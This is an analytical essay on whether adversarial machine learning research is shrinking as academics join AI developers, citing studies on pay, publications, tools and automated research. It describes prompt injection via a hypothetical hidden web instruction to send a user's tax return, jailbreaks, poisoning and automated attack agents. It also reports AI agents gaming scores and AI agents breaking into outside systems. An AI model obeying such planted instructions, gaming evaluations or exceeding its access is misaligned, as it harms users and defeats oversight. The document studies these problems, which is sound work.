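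Apertus would suit robustness researchers in one respect, because they could design attacks with full knowledge of the model and nobody could change it without their noticing. But their findings might not apply to commercial products, since the 2023 jailbreaks developed on open models often worked on OpenAI's models but hardly ever on Claude.

Their second proposal is to share pay more equally within research teams, with universities raising graduate stipends and postdoc salaries and limiting the growth of pay for star professors. Brookings recommends nearly the opposite, an American version of the Canada Research Chairs, which fund competitive salaries for selected academics. Which plan would help adversarial machine learning depends on whether the field has a greater shortage of students or supervisors. Sanders and Schneier's plan would make a doctorate more attractive, but it would also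 make it easier for companies to hire the professors who supervise doctoral students.

They also want universities to reward public work in tenure and promotion decisions, including advising governments, helping nonprofits, and publishing and maintaining open-source software. This could make a real difference to robustness research, where, as Carlini complained, researchers gain nothing by breaking their own defences. If universities gave credit for well-maintained attack tools, researchers would have more reason to work on them, and other teams could use them to test their defences before publishing.

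Sanders and Schneier want universities to defend intellectual freedom, and they cite evidence that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower in jobs that let them publish than in jobs that forbid it. But this advantage does little against an offer many times a professor's salary, and companies that let their staff publish have it too.

Others would rely more on governments. Brookings supports public computing for researchers, easier immigration for AI specialists, and access for academics to audit the most important commercial systems. It describes the proposed American computing programme, at $2.6 billion over six years, as modest compared with what companies spend. Klinger and colleagues see the same problem of scale, and suggest that regulators could penalise companies for algorithmic failures, which would give them a reason to try other methods.

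Chesterman and Loy propose that universities stop competing to build the most advanced models and concentrate on judging research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Adversarial machine learning suits this role unusually well because researchers can break a model they didn't build. They still need access to it, so for closed models the proposal would work only alongside the right to audit that Brookings recommends.

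## The case for doing robustness work inside the developers

People who defend the move into companies start from the fact that a robustness researcher at an AI company can repair a model, while one at a university can usually only show that it is broken. They can also answer the worry that the public is losing its testers, because a flaw fixed before release never reaches the public. Of the researchers who made the move, Carlini gave the most detailed reasons, in a note of March 2025.

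### Carlini's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlini took several months to choose Anthropic over a university post or a new security nonprofit. He had already worked out much of the logistics for the nonprofit.

He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release, though he limited this claim to the near term. He had spent years breaking other people's defences after they were published, and inside a company he could use the same skill before anyone relied on a defence.

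Carlini's second reason was that he was better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs. He thought his papers were compelling in large part because he implemented things well, and that universities and nonprofits needed skills he didn't have. If he was right, a university would have gained less from hiring him than his papers suggest. This partly answers the argument that public research loses a professor's future students, but only for people like Carlini, not for Kolter and Madry, who had already built careers as professors.

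Carlini also thought that Anthropic was the easiest choice to reverse. If the job went badly, he could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off. At a nonprofit or a university, he would have had to stay two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money and other people's time. But a professor with six doctoral students can't leave as easily, so this reason is also strongest for someone who supervises nobody.

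He acknowledged the obvious objection that he was leaving one large company for another. In more than twenty hours of conversations, people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, had consistently told him that they wanted to make the whole field safer. He argued that a company doesn't want anything, and that what matters is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard. Even so, he advised readers to "never trust a company completely". He also wrote that working at such companies has downsides, and that he would probably rethink everything if artificial general intelligence looked possible within a few years.

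### Madry's reasons for returning to OpenAI

Madry went back to working at a company because of fast progress, which Carlini gave as a reason to reconsider working at one. In May 2026 Madry thought making AI more useful to people mattered most, but by October he put safety first.

Pachocki, the chief scientist who had asked Madry to return, had already called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In a passage that Willison quoted, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Altman's reason for wanting Madry back was that the safety and security challenges were "immense" and Madry had excellent skills for them.

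These were short posts welcoming a colleague, so they are weak evidence of what Madry will be able to change. They do show that a company's chief scientist may ask an employee for advice on its strategy, which is one attraction of working inside a developer. Infobae expected the two men to decide which safety controls a model needs before release, but the posts it quoted mention only broader questions such as pace and strategy.

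### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

The defence for image classifiers that Madry and others published in 2018 shows why it helps to control how a model is trained. At each step of training, a program attacks the model as it then stands, and the training adjusts the model to answer correctly despite the attack. If $\theta$ stands for the model's internal settings and $L$ for its error, the aim is

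$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

The attacker's half of the problem, inside the brackets, is to find the altered picture $x'$ that increases the error most while staying within the limit $\varepsilon$. The developer's half, outside the brackets, is to choose the settings $\theta$ that keep this worst-case error small on average over the training pictures. An outsider can do the attacker's half, though less well without seeing $\theta$, but only someone who can retrain the model can do the developer's half. Language models have no such precise limit $\varepsilon$, but the work divides in the same way, because only the developer's staff can add training examples or change what the training rewards.

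Insiders also see far more of the system. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a list of resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to open some of these to four outside organisations, which reduces the insiders' advantage.

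Monitoring shows a company how people misuse its product, which outsiders have to guess. It also helps the company limit harm without making the model more robust. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, passes cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model, according to Last Week in AI (2026). An attacker whose request goes to the weaker model gets less help even if the jailbreak works. To set up such a system well, a company needs to know what dangerous requests look like and how many harmless ones the system will catch by mistake.

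A developer's staff can also attack a model months before its release, when some of the dangers have already begun. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training: early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher who tests only finished products could not have prevented either problem.

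Finally, insiders can get a launch delayed. Infobae reported that OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, wrote in November that the leaders of both companies had cited their own voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models. They were asking for stricter regulation at the time, so they had reason to present the pauses favourably. The pauses are still the best evidence in the case for working inside developers, because no outside researcher could have ordered one. It isn't public whether a robustness researcher's findings led to any of them.

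### The same flaw before and after release

In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter asked whether an AI agent that comes across malicious text on the internet might accidentally leak data, an attack known as prompt injection. No developer appears to have published a matched pair of cases, one caught before release and one after, so the example that follows is invented.

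Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads web pages and can open its user's files. Someone can hide a line on a page telling the assistant to send the user's tax return to an outside address. A researcher at the company tries 1,000 versions of this trick, and the assistant obeys ten of them. She adds training examples in which the assistant reads such orders and ignores them. She also persuades the product team to make the assistant ask its user before sending a file to a new address. Then she attacks the repaired version, using what she knows about the repair. This work delays the launch by two weeks, but it happens before any user has lost a file.

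Now suppose that she misses the flaw and an outside researcher finds it a month after launch. He can't see the training data, so he reports the wording that worked. The company can quickly block that wording, but retraining takes longer, and customers who rely on automatic sending will complain if it stops. Meanwhile, criminals have found the trick too. If 200,000 assistants a day read pages that criminals have altered, and 1% obey, the criminals get 2,000 files a day. If the repair takes ten days, they get 20,000 files, which nobody can take back.

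The early discovery is better for the company's users. It may be worse for users of other companies' products, because an outsider would probably publish the flaw and an insider may not, in which case a rival could release an assistant with the same flaw. The example also assumes that the researcher attacks her own company's product as hard as a stranger would, even as a launch date approaches.

### Professors who keep their university posts

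A professor can influence release decisions without leaving a university. Kolter still runs his department at Carnegie Mellon while chairing OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that O'Brien says can halt the release of an unsafe model. Kolter said the committee could, for example, ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until particular safeguards were in place.

The best argument for this arrangement is that release decisions depend on test results that are easy to misread. A director with no background in security might be reassured to hear that almost no attacks succeeded, but someone who has broken defences, as Kolter did with the 2023 jailbreaks, will ask whether the attackers knew how the defence worked and how long they tried. OpenAI gets that judgement, and the university keeps a professor who can still supervise students.

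However, Kolter described a job much wider than robustness. Besides agents that leak data, he mentioned the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and effects on users' mental health. His knowledge of attacks is more relevant to some of these risks than to others. Directors also depend on the company's staff for evidence, since they don't run the tests or retrain the model themselves.

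It is hard to tell how much difference Kolter has made. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has criticised OpenAI, thought Kolter was a good choice but said nobody yet knew whether the company's safety commitments would change anything or were "just the words on paper".

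A researcher can join a company's board without approving of the company. Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the same committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also wanted the world to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can check, so he did not see his seat as a substitute for outside scrutiny.

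More professors may soon get such offers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review their compliance with a White House accord on AI. Some of those committees will probably want a member who knows how models fail.

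### Whether companies listen to their researchers

Inside access is of little use if managers ignore what researchers find. Carlini relied on the people he had met and on Anthropic's procedures, and both can change. OpenAI's recent history gives reasons for doubt. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded the Preparedness team that Madry had set up, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned and wrote that AI companies were not being careful enough.

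OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", the central claim of the case for working inside. They added that these staff depend on outside experts to work out what to do about those risks, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in the Hindustan Times, reports OpenAI's position that it fired the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". The three dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

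The three say they could disagree openly until then, so their account isn't wholly discouraging. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees later used in a petition. OpenAI put the word in the title of its August post, so at least the term had reached the company's leaders. None of the three was known mainly for adversarial machine learning, and the dispute concerned the design of future models. A researcher who reports a specific jailbreak may find the company more receptive, because it can fix the problem without changing its plans.

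Managers may also listen to a robustness researcher on other subjects. Madry returned to OpenAI to advise on pace and strategy, so the company will need other people to attack its models.

### Whether competitors share what they learn

Carlini thought safety should not be a competitive advantage. As he understood Anthropic's policy, the company kept its methods for training better models to itself but published its safety research. If every developer published its safety research, an insider's discovery could protect the users of all their products. For example, the 2023 jailbreaks worked far more often on OpenAI's and Google's models than on Claude, so an explanation of why Claude resisted them would have helped both rivals.

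Developers have begun to cooperate more formally. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (republished in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the work had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). The three companies also plan a joint standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. None of these reports establishes that the companies will tell one another how they make their models resist attacks.

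Sharing is likely to be hardest where safety depends on the model's design. Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, but told its own staff not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. It would have even more reason to keep its designs, including any that make Claude harder to attack, from OpenAI and Google, which sell competing models.

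## The case that access and computing power matter more than who employs the researchers

One view is that a researcher's employer matters mainly because of the access and computing power that come with the job. Critics and defenders of the movement both assume instead that the employer itself decides what she can do. A researcher who leaves a developer for a university keeps her skill, but she can no longer read the internal settings of the developer's models, retrain them, or switch off their filters one by one to see which stopped an attack. If those are the real limits on outside work, universities could rehire every professor they have lost and still learn little more about commercial models.

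People who take this view claim that university researchers lack access and computing power, that talented researchers achieve little without them, and that people with access achieve a good deal even when they aren't famous. The first claim is much easier to support than the second.

### What universities lack

Four economists who tracked 42,000 AI researchers through American employment records write in a Becker Friedman Institute paper that huge datasets, specialised chips and cloud computing have given AI research fixed costs that few universities can afford, which has shifted the advantage to companies. They suggest that policy on public computing and access to data may matter as much as research subsidies.

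This is their interpretation, not one of the ten facts they measured. Their records cover jobs, pay, papers and patents, so the data can't show whether researchers left for chips or salary. The top 1% of company researchers earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, which would be reason enough to leave even a university with plenty of chips.

In their 2025 paper "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", Rando and colleagues show how a shortage of computing power affects adversarial machine learning. One of their examples is poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. To measure the effect properly, a researcher compares a model trained on the planted data with one trained on clean data. A student can do this with a small image classifier, but the experiment needs at least two training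 runs, and each can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

Some experiments that need less computing power fail for lack of access. An AI assistant may use several tools before a prompt injection succeeds or fails, and researchers often can't see the steps in between, so they don't know which part of the attack to improve. Companies also protect their products with layers of filters and keep the filters' workings secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this shields users from harmful content, but they warn that it prevents rigorous testing and that keeping researchers out has led to serious security breaches. Outsiders who test anyway risk losing their accounts.

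The same paper also gives reasons to doubt that access is the main limit. Results are hard to reproduce in four of the six research areas it covers, but success is hard to define in all six. A professor with unlimited chips and a copy of Claude would still have to decide whether an answer was harmful. Skilled people find many of the best attacks on language models by writing ordinary text, which requires no access to the internals. The claim that talent achieves little without access therefore holds for poisoning but is doubtful for jailbreaks.

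### Nine thousand papers on one problem

In 2024 Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared making AI systems safe with his own field's attempt to make image classifiers robust. In remarks that Willison quoted, he said the field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very very very limited progress on this one small problem".

That is about two and a half papers a day. If so much work achieved so little, the public may not have lost much when some of the people who did it left. Supporters of the third view can fairly cite the remark against anyone who measures the field's health by its headcount.

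But the remark counts just as much against the third view. Researchers studying image classifiers had the access and computing power that outsiders now lack, yet made very little progress in ten years. The simplest explanation is that the problem is very hard.

Carlini was talking about defences, though. He also said that finding the flaws had been essentially trivial in principle, and outside scrutiny consists mostly of finding flaws. In 2020, four researchers with full access broke all thirteen defences they examined. So the history of image classifiers supports the narrower claim that outsiders with full access can reliably check whether a defence works.

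### What less famous researchers achieve with access

In *Claudini* (2026), a team from the MATS programme, Imperial College London and research institutes in Tübingen gave AI coding agents the task of improving on more than thirty published attacks against language models. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the earlier methods and their scores, wrote a new variant and tested it within a fixed computing budget, repeating this cycle about a hundred times in each run.

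The resulting attacks beat all the published ones. The best of them succeeded on all 50 test instructions against a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection and that the agent had never worked on. The best earlier method, after careful tuning, succeeded on 82%.

The team didn't need a famous attacker, but its attacks use the models' internals, so it worked on open-weight models. Its results therefore don't show how well ChatGPT or Claude would resist. The team also relied on earlier attackers' published methods. An agent that began with one of these methods instead of the whole library did far worse, and most of the progress came from recombining and tuning other people's ideas. The team found no fundamentally new method, though it thinks a better set-up might produce one. If attackers who join companies publish less, such agents will have fewer new ideas to recombine.

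Preparing to give outsiders access can also reveal problems before they have looked at anything. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. While preparing records to share with METR, it found transcripts that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

### AI agents as researchers

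If AI systems can do part of the research themselves, it may matter even less where the human researchers work. Early results were modest. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether an AI agent could break defences for image classifiers without help. The agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger model broke more of the real ones (21%) but, surprisingly, fewer of the exercises (54%).

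*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair models and not only break them. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on a single chip, and received a score. Agents could see and build on each other's results. Before scoring, another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

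The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers. If $b$ is the untrained model's result on a test and $s$ is its result after training, the score is

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A model that behaved well 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards scores one half. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results so that a method earned nothing unless it improved all of them. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

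For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The team carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

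The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. When the agents began from a human idea, they did no better than when they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips, and tried about 150 methods. A single human idea took eight hours of a researcher's time, which cost $1,200.

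Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. They add that stronger researchers with more time and better incentives might have done better. The agents' result is also the best of those roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its other abilities, so the agents had very little to beat there.

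Anthropic's summary makes the gap between the agents and the human researchers look wider than it is. It reports that, on deception, the agents covered 85% of the distance to perfect behaviour and six human researchers covered 20%. But the human figure is the average of the six proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

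The study has another weakness for adversarial machine learning: it did not test the agents' jailbreak defences against adaptive attacks, the kind that has broken most defences in the past. It evaluated them on three styles of attack, a test the agents had never seen, and simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

### Who obtains access

Some who worry about the departures, including in Schneier on Security, value universities as independent critics. They can reply that developers help decide which outsiders get access. Chen worked on the August study as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so Anthropic had chosen who would use its agents and chips. *Claudini* came partly from MATS, where Carlini is a mentor in the Anthropic stream. Little-known researchers may not need a well-known researcher on their team, but they often get access to the models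 through a programme that a developer or its staff help to run.

A university that loses its best-known attack researchers could therefore lose the people whose requests a developer is most likely to answer. Rando has moved from ETH Zürich to Anthropic since the first version of his paper, so two of its four authors now work at the kind of company whose secrecy they criticised. However, METR obtained its access as an organisation, and nobody has published a comparison of the requests developers accept and those they refuse.

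### Who chooses the target

Even if agents can carry out an attack, someone has to decide what is worth attacking. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish research tasks with a clear test of success from tasks on which experts can reasonably disagree. They are concerned with research into whether powerful models are safe, which nobody can measure directly. They expect people to keep setting targets and broad directions in the early stages of automation. Automated red-teaming still involves judgements about which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the result.

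They also fear that agents' mistakes will be harder to catch than human ones, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. This worry applies less to attacks whose success is easy to check, such as getting an assistant to send a user's tax return to a stranger. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a jailbreak is dangerous.

Both experiments with agents needed this sort of supervision. In the August study, people chose the ten behaviours and the tests, and Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents produced. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In the *Claudini* work, one agent found a shortcut that improved its score without producing a better attack, and the team had to tell it to stop. The human ideas that failed to help the agents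 in August were about methods, so experienced researchers may now add more by noticing faults that nobody has written a test for than by suggesting how to fix known ones.

### Whose computers the agents use

Automated research could also make outsiders more dependent on developers, because the most capable agents run on the developers' models and chips. A company can raise the price of its agent or stop it from helping with attacks. However, Anthropic has released the code for its August experiments, and a university with a few chips could repeat most of them because each method needs one chip for half an hour.

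Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, not far below the 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat this experiment, because only Anthropic has that early version.

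Outsiders have some choice of agent. In the *Claudini* experiments, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. A university group could therefore attack an open-weight model without relying on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for its agent, but it would still lack access to the internals of closed models, whichever agent it used.

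## Whether university robustness research has shrunk

A decline in university robustness research could mean that its groups publish fewer papers, train fewer people, or do less important work. Any of these can happen without the others, though people who worry about the departures often treat them as a single loss. A group whose professor has left may publish as much as ever while her last students finish their doctorates, and a field can publish more papers every year even as they become less important.

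Economists have carefully measured the fall in papers, but only for AI research as a whole and for people who moved before ChatGPT. The evidence on robustness alone is much more limited, and the best of it concerns software tools rather than papers.

### Where AI researchers work and publish

The Becker Friedman Institute paper tracks its 42,000 American researchers from 2001 to 2021. It matches authors in a large database of papers to the earnings records that employers file with state unemployment insurance offices, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs in the United States. This avoids the main weakness of lists built from author affiliations, because people who join a company and never publish again still appear in the earnings records.

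By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The economists count nearly every employer outside higher education as industry, including banks and hospitals as well as Google. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less over roughly the same period, from 27% to 32%. These shares imply that the average university researcher wrote about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start and about 4.5 times as many at the end, though the exact ratios depend on how the economists counted papers with authors from both.

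The number of AI researchers in universities probably grew even as their share of the field fell. The number in industry rose from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to about 18,000 in 2011–2021. Even if industry's share had risen from 48% to 68% between those decades, the number in universities would have grown by about 4%. The two decades' average shares were probably closer together than that, so the real growth was probably larger.

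Some of the growth was in students. The average pay of university AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, and the economists think this is partly because doctoral students and adjunct lecturers made up a larger share of them. On these figures, the number of AI researchers at American universities grew up to 2021, though more slowly than in industry. It may have fallen since.

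### How the economists measured the fall in papers

The most widely quoted result is that researchers publish 65% fewer papers a year after a permanent move to industry. The economists compared researchers who moved to industry with researchers who moved between universities, matching them on field, age and the year of the move. They did not use researchers who stayed put as the comparison because people who change jobs differ from people who don't. Those who move may be more ambitious, or they may have just failed to get tenure.

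They then looked at each person's output from three years before the move to three years after it, taking the year just before the move as the baseline. In simplified form, if $C$ is the average number of papers a year by people who went to industry and $U$ is the average for people who changed universities, they estimated

$$\frac{C_{+3} / C_{-1}}{U_{+3} / U_{-1}} = e^{-1.04} \approx 0.35$$

where the small numbers count years from the move. Suppose that both groups wrote four papers in the year before moving, and that three years later the people at new universities are writing five. The result says that the people in industry are then writing about 1.75, which is 65% below five. (The economists also give the fall as 64% and 63% in places.)

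Most people who moved kept publishing, but less often. The chance that a researcher published anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, which the economists describe as about a third. Patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, and the chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

There is good reason to trust the comparison, because the two groups' output followed similar paths in the years before the move, so the researchers who went to industry had not already started to slow down. But matching on age and field doesn't account for why someone took a company job, and a person who was tired of writing papers would be more likely to take one. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect who moves rather than the effect of working at a company.

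The 65% figure is harder to apply to today's developers because it covers moves to all sorts of employers between 2004 and 2018. De Agostini gives the same figure in his summary of The Atlantic's article about professors now joining OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, but it probably comes from this research and so describes an earlier generation of researchers. The fall could be larger now, since Google was fairly open about publishing in those years. For robustness researchers it could also be smaller, since developers still publish a good deal of safety research.

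The economists mention robustness only in their conclusion. They think universities are well placed to do long-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect because of commercial incentives. That is plausible, but they don't test it with their data, and Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that company papers were more likely than others to be about adversarial examples.

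### Citations and disruptiveness

A 2025 paper by Jurowetzki, Hain and two colleagues, on what they call the hoarding of AI researchers, suggests that researchers who publish less are also doing worse work. It covers 1.7 million AI papers and 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021, according to a summary in an inventory of 105 studies by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less novel, less disruptive and less often cited their papers became.

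"Disruptive" has a technical meaning here. A disruptive paper replaces earlier work, while a consolidating one builds on it, and citations offer a rough way to tell them apart. Suppose that $n_i$ later papers cite a work but nothing in its reference list, $n_j$ cite the work together with something in its list, and $n_k$ cite only things in the list. A common score is

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

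A score near 1 means later researchers stopped citing the earlier work, while a score near −1 means they kept citing it alongside the new work.

The disruption index is poorly suited to adversarial machine learning. Suppose a hypothetical paper breaks thirteen published defences and cites them all. Of 100 later papers that cite the attack paper or any of the defences, 20 cite only the attack paper, 70 cite it together with a defence, and 10 cite only a defence. The attack paper scores (20 − 70)/100 = −0.5, which classes it as consolidating even though it overturned thirteen claims. A robustness researcher whose work became "less disruptive" after a move might have begun re-testing other people's defences, which is more useful to the public than most new ideas.

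The timing raises a second doubt. Most of the studies that Wu and colleagues collected found that science as a whole has become less disruptive, so the work of someone who never changed jobs would probably show some decline too. AI is one of the exceptions. Tang and colleagues (also in the inventory) found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, when people were leaving universities at an increasing rate. The work of those who left may still have become less disruptive, with the people who stayed or newcomers doing the disruptive work. But the overall rise makes it hard to argue that the departures drained AI research of new ideas.

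By contrast, Cao and Cai found that nearly all kinds of AI patent have become less disruptive over the past two decades, and researchers produce more patents after they leave universities.

### Professors and new graduates

Counting departing professors comes closer to measuring lost training, because professors supervise the next generation. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups.

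The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at just four companies in the summer of 2026, and observers thought that this was an undercount. This total doesn't show that departures have risen sharply from 14 a year, because it covers everyone working at the four companies at one time, whenever they had arrived. It also includes physicists, economists and philosophers. Anthropic's recent recruits included a theoretical physicist from Maryland and a philosopher from Texas, neither of whom would have been expected to supervise doctoral research on jailbreaks.

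The annual rate at which AI researchers leave universities is a better guide. In the Becker Friedman Institute data, it rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021 for researchers under 40. Younger researchers leave far more often than older ones. A 32-year-old who leaves has no students yet to take with her, but the university loses the students she might have supervised over the next thirty years.

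About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Joey Gonzalez likewise expects most of his Berkeley colleagues now on leave to stay at their companies. The share who stay could be higher this time, because the gap in computing power between companies and universities is wider than it was before 2021.

The departures soon affect students in some places. De Agostini lists cancelled courses and fewer chances to work with leading researchers. Some professors who stay also have less time because they hold a second job. The share of university AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figures are probably higher because the earnings records leave out most consulting.

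New graduates have also moved towards industry. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI doctorates went to industry and 41.6% to universities, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr. By 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20%. Most of this change came before ChatGPT, and the industry share in 2022 was only slightly higher than the nearly 70% other researchers had reported for 2020.

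The share of graduates staying in universities fell, but their number would have held steady if the total number of graduates had slightly more than doubled between 2011 and 2022. That may well have happened, given how quickly AI grew. But hiring has certainly changed for universities, which now compete for people most of whose classmates took company jobs.

These figures cover AI doctorates of every kind. Nasr, Salman and Rando all went from university groups to developers, but they are poor evidence of a pattern because they came to notice through their jobs at developers. University groups often list their former students' jobs on their websites, so one could count how many robustness graduates went to industry. If a group had ten graduates since 2022 and they behaved like AI graduates in general, about seven would have gone to industry, but the number would vary by chance and fall between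 five and nine more than nine times in ten. One group's list could therefore show that robustness graduates are unusual only if nearly all of them, or very few, had gone to companies. Pooling several groups would help, provided the groups were not chosen because their former students were famous.

### Open-source robustness tools

The best count specific to robustness is of software. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 free tools for testing how models behave under attack or other stress. Each typically contains a dozen or more published attacks that a student can run on her own model in an afternoon. Such tools are a fair sign of a field's health because they let people test defences with attacks they didn't invent.

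Owotogbe and colleagues began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison. They then searched GitHub with 43 search terms, inspected 334 candidates by hand and kept 17 more. They write that 79% of the 28 tools came from universities, but in their list of the tools they label 20 (71%) as academic, seven as industrial and one as the work of an individual.

The list also gives the year work on each tool began, so readers can compare the years before and after the movement to developers accelerated.

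| Work began | Universities | Companies | Individuals | All tools | University tools per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 2022–2025 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1.8 |

After 2021, universities started slightly fewer tools per year than before, but only because they had started six in 2019. Without that year, the earlier rate is 1.4 a year, which is lower than the later one. The universities' share hardly changed, at 72% before 2022 and 70% afterwards. There is no sign here that university tool-building collapsed after ChatGPT, though with so few tools a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

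Maintenance looks worse. Tools need regular work because the software they run on changes and new attacks appear. On 21 January 2026, only five of the 28 tools had any changes to their main code in the previous 180 days. Three of the five came from universities, but only one of those three dated from before 2022. CleverHans, the tool with the most followers on GitHub, had not changed since 2023.

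The departures may not explain this inactivity. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of all such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years and only 30% are still active after five. At that rate, most of the tools that universities started in 2019 would have stopped being active by 2023 or 2024 even if no researchers had left. These projects often depend on a single paper or grant, and work on them tends to stop when the paper is finished or the grant ends. An inactive tool may still be useful, since a finished attack on image classifiers may need no further changes.

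Company tools did a little better, with two of seven active. One is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM gave to the Linux Foundation's AI arm in 2020. It has 109 contributors and is still growing in popularity. It probably survived more because it has a permanent home than because it came from a company, since another company tool, PromptBench, is the only one of the 28 whose owner has formally closed it to changes.

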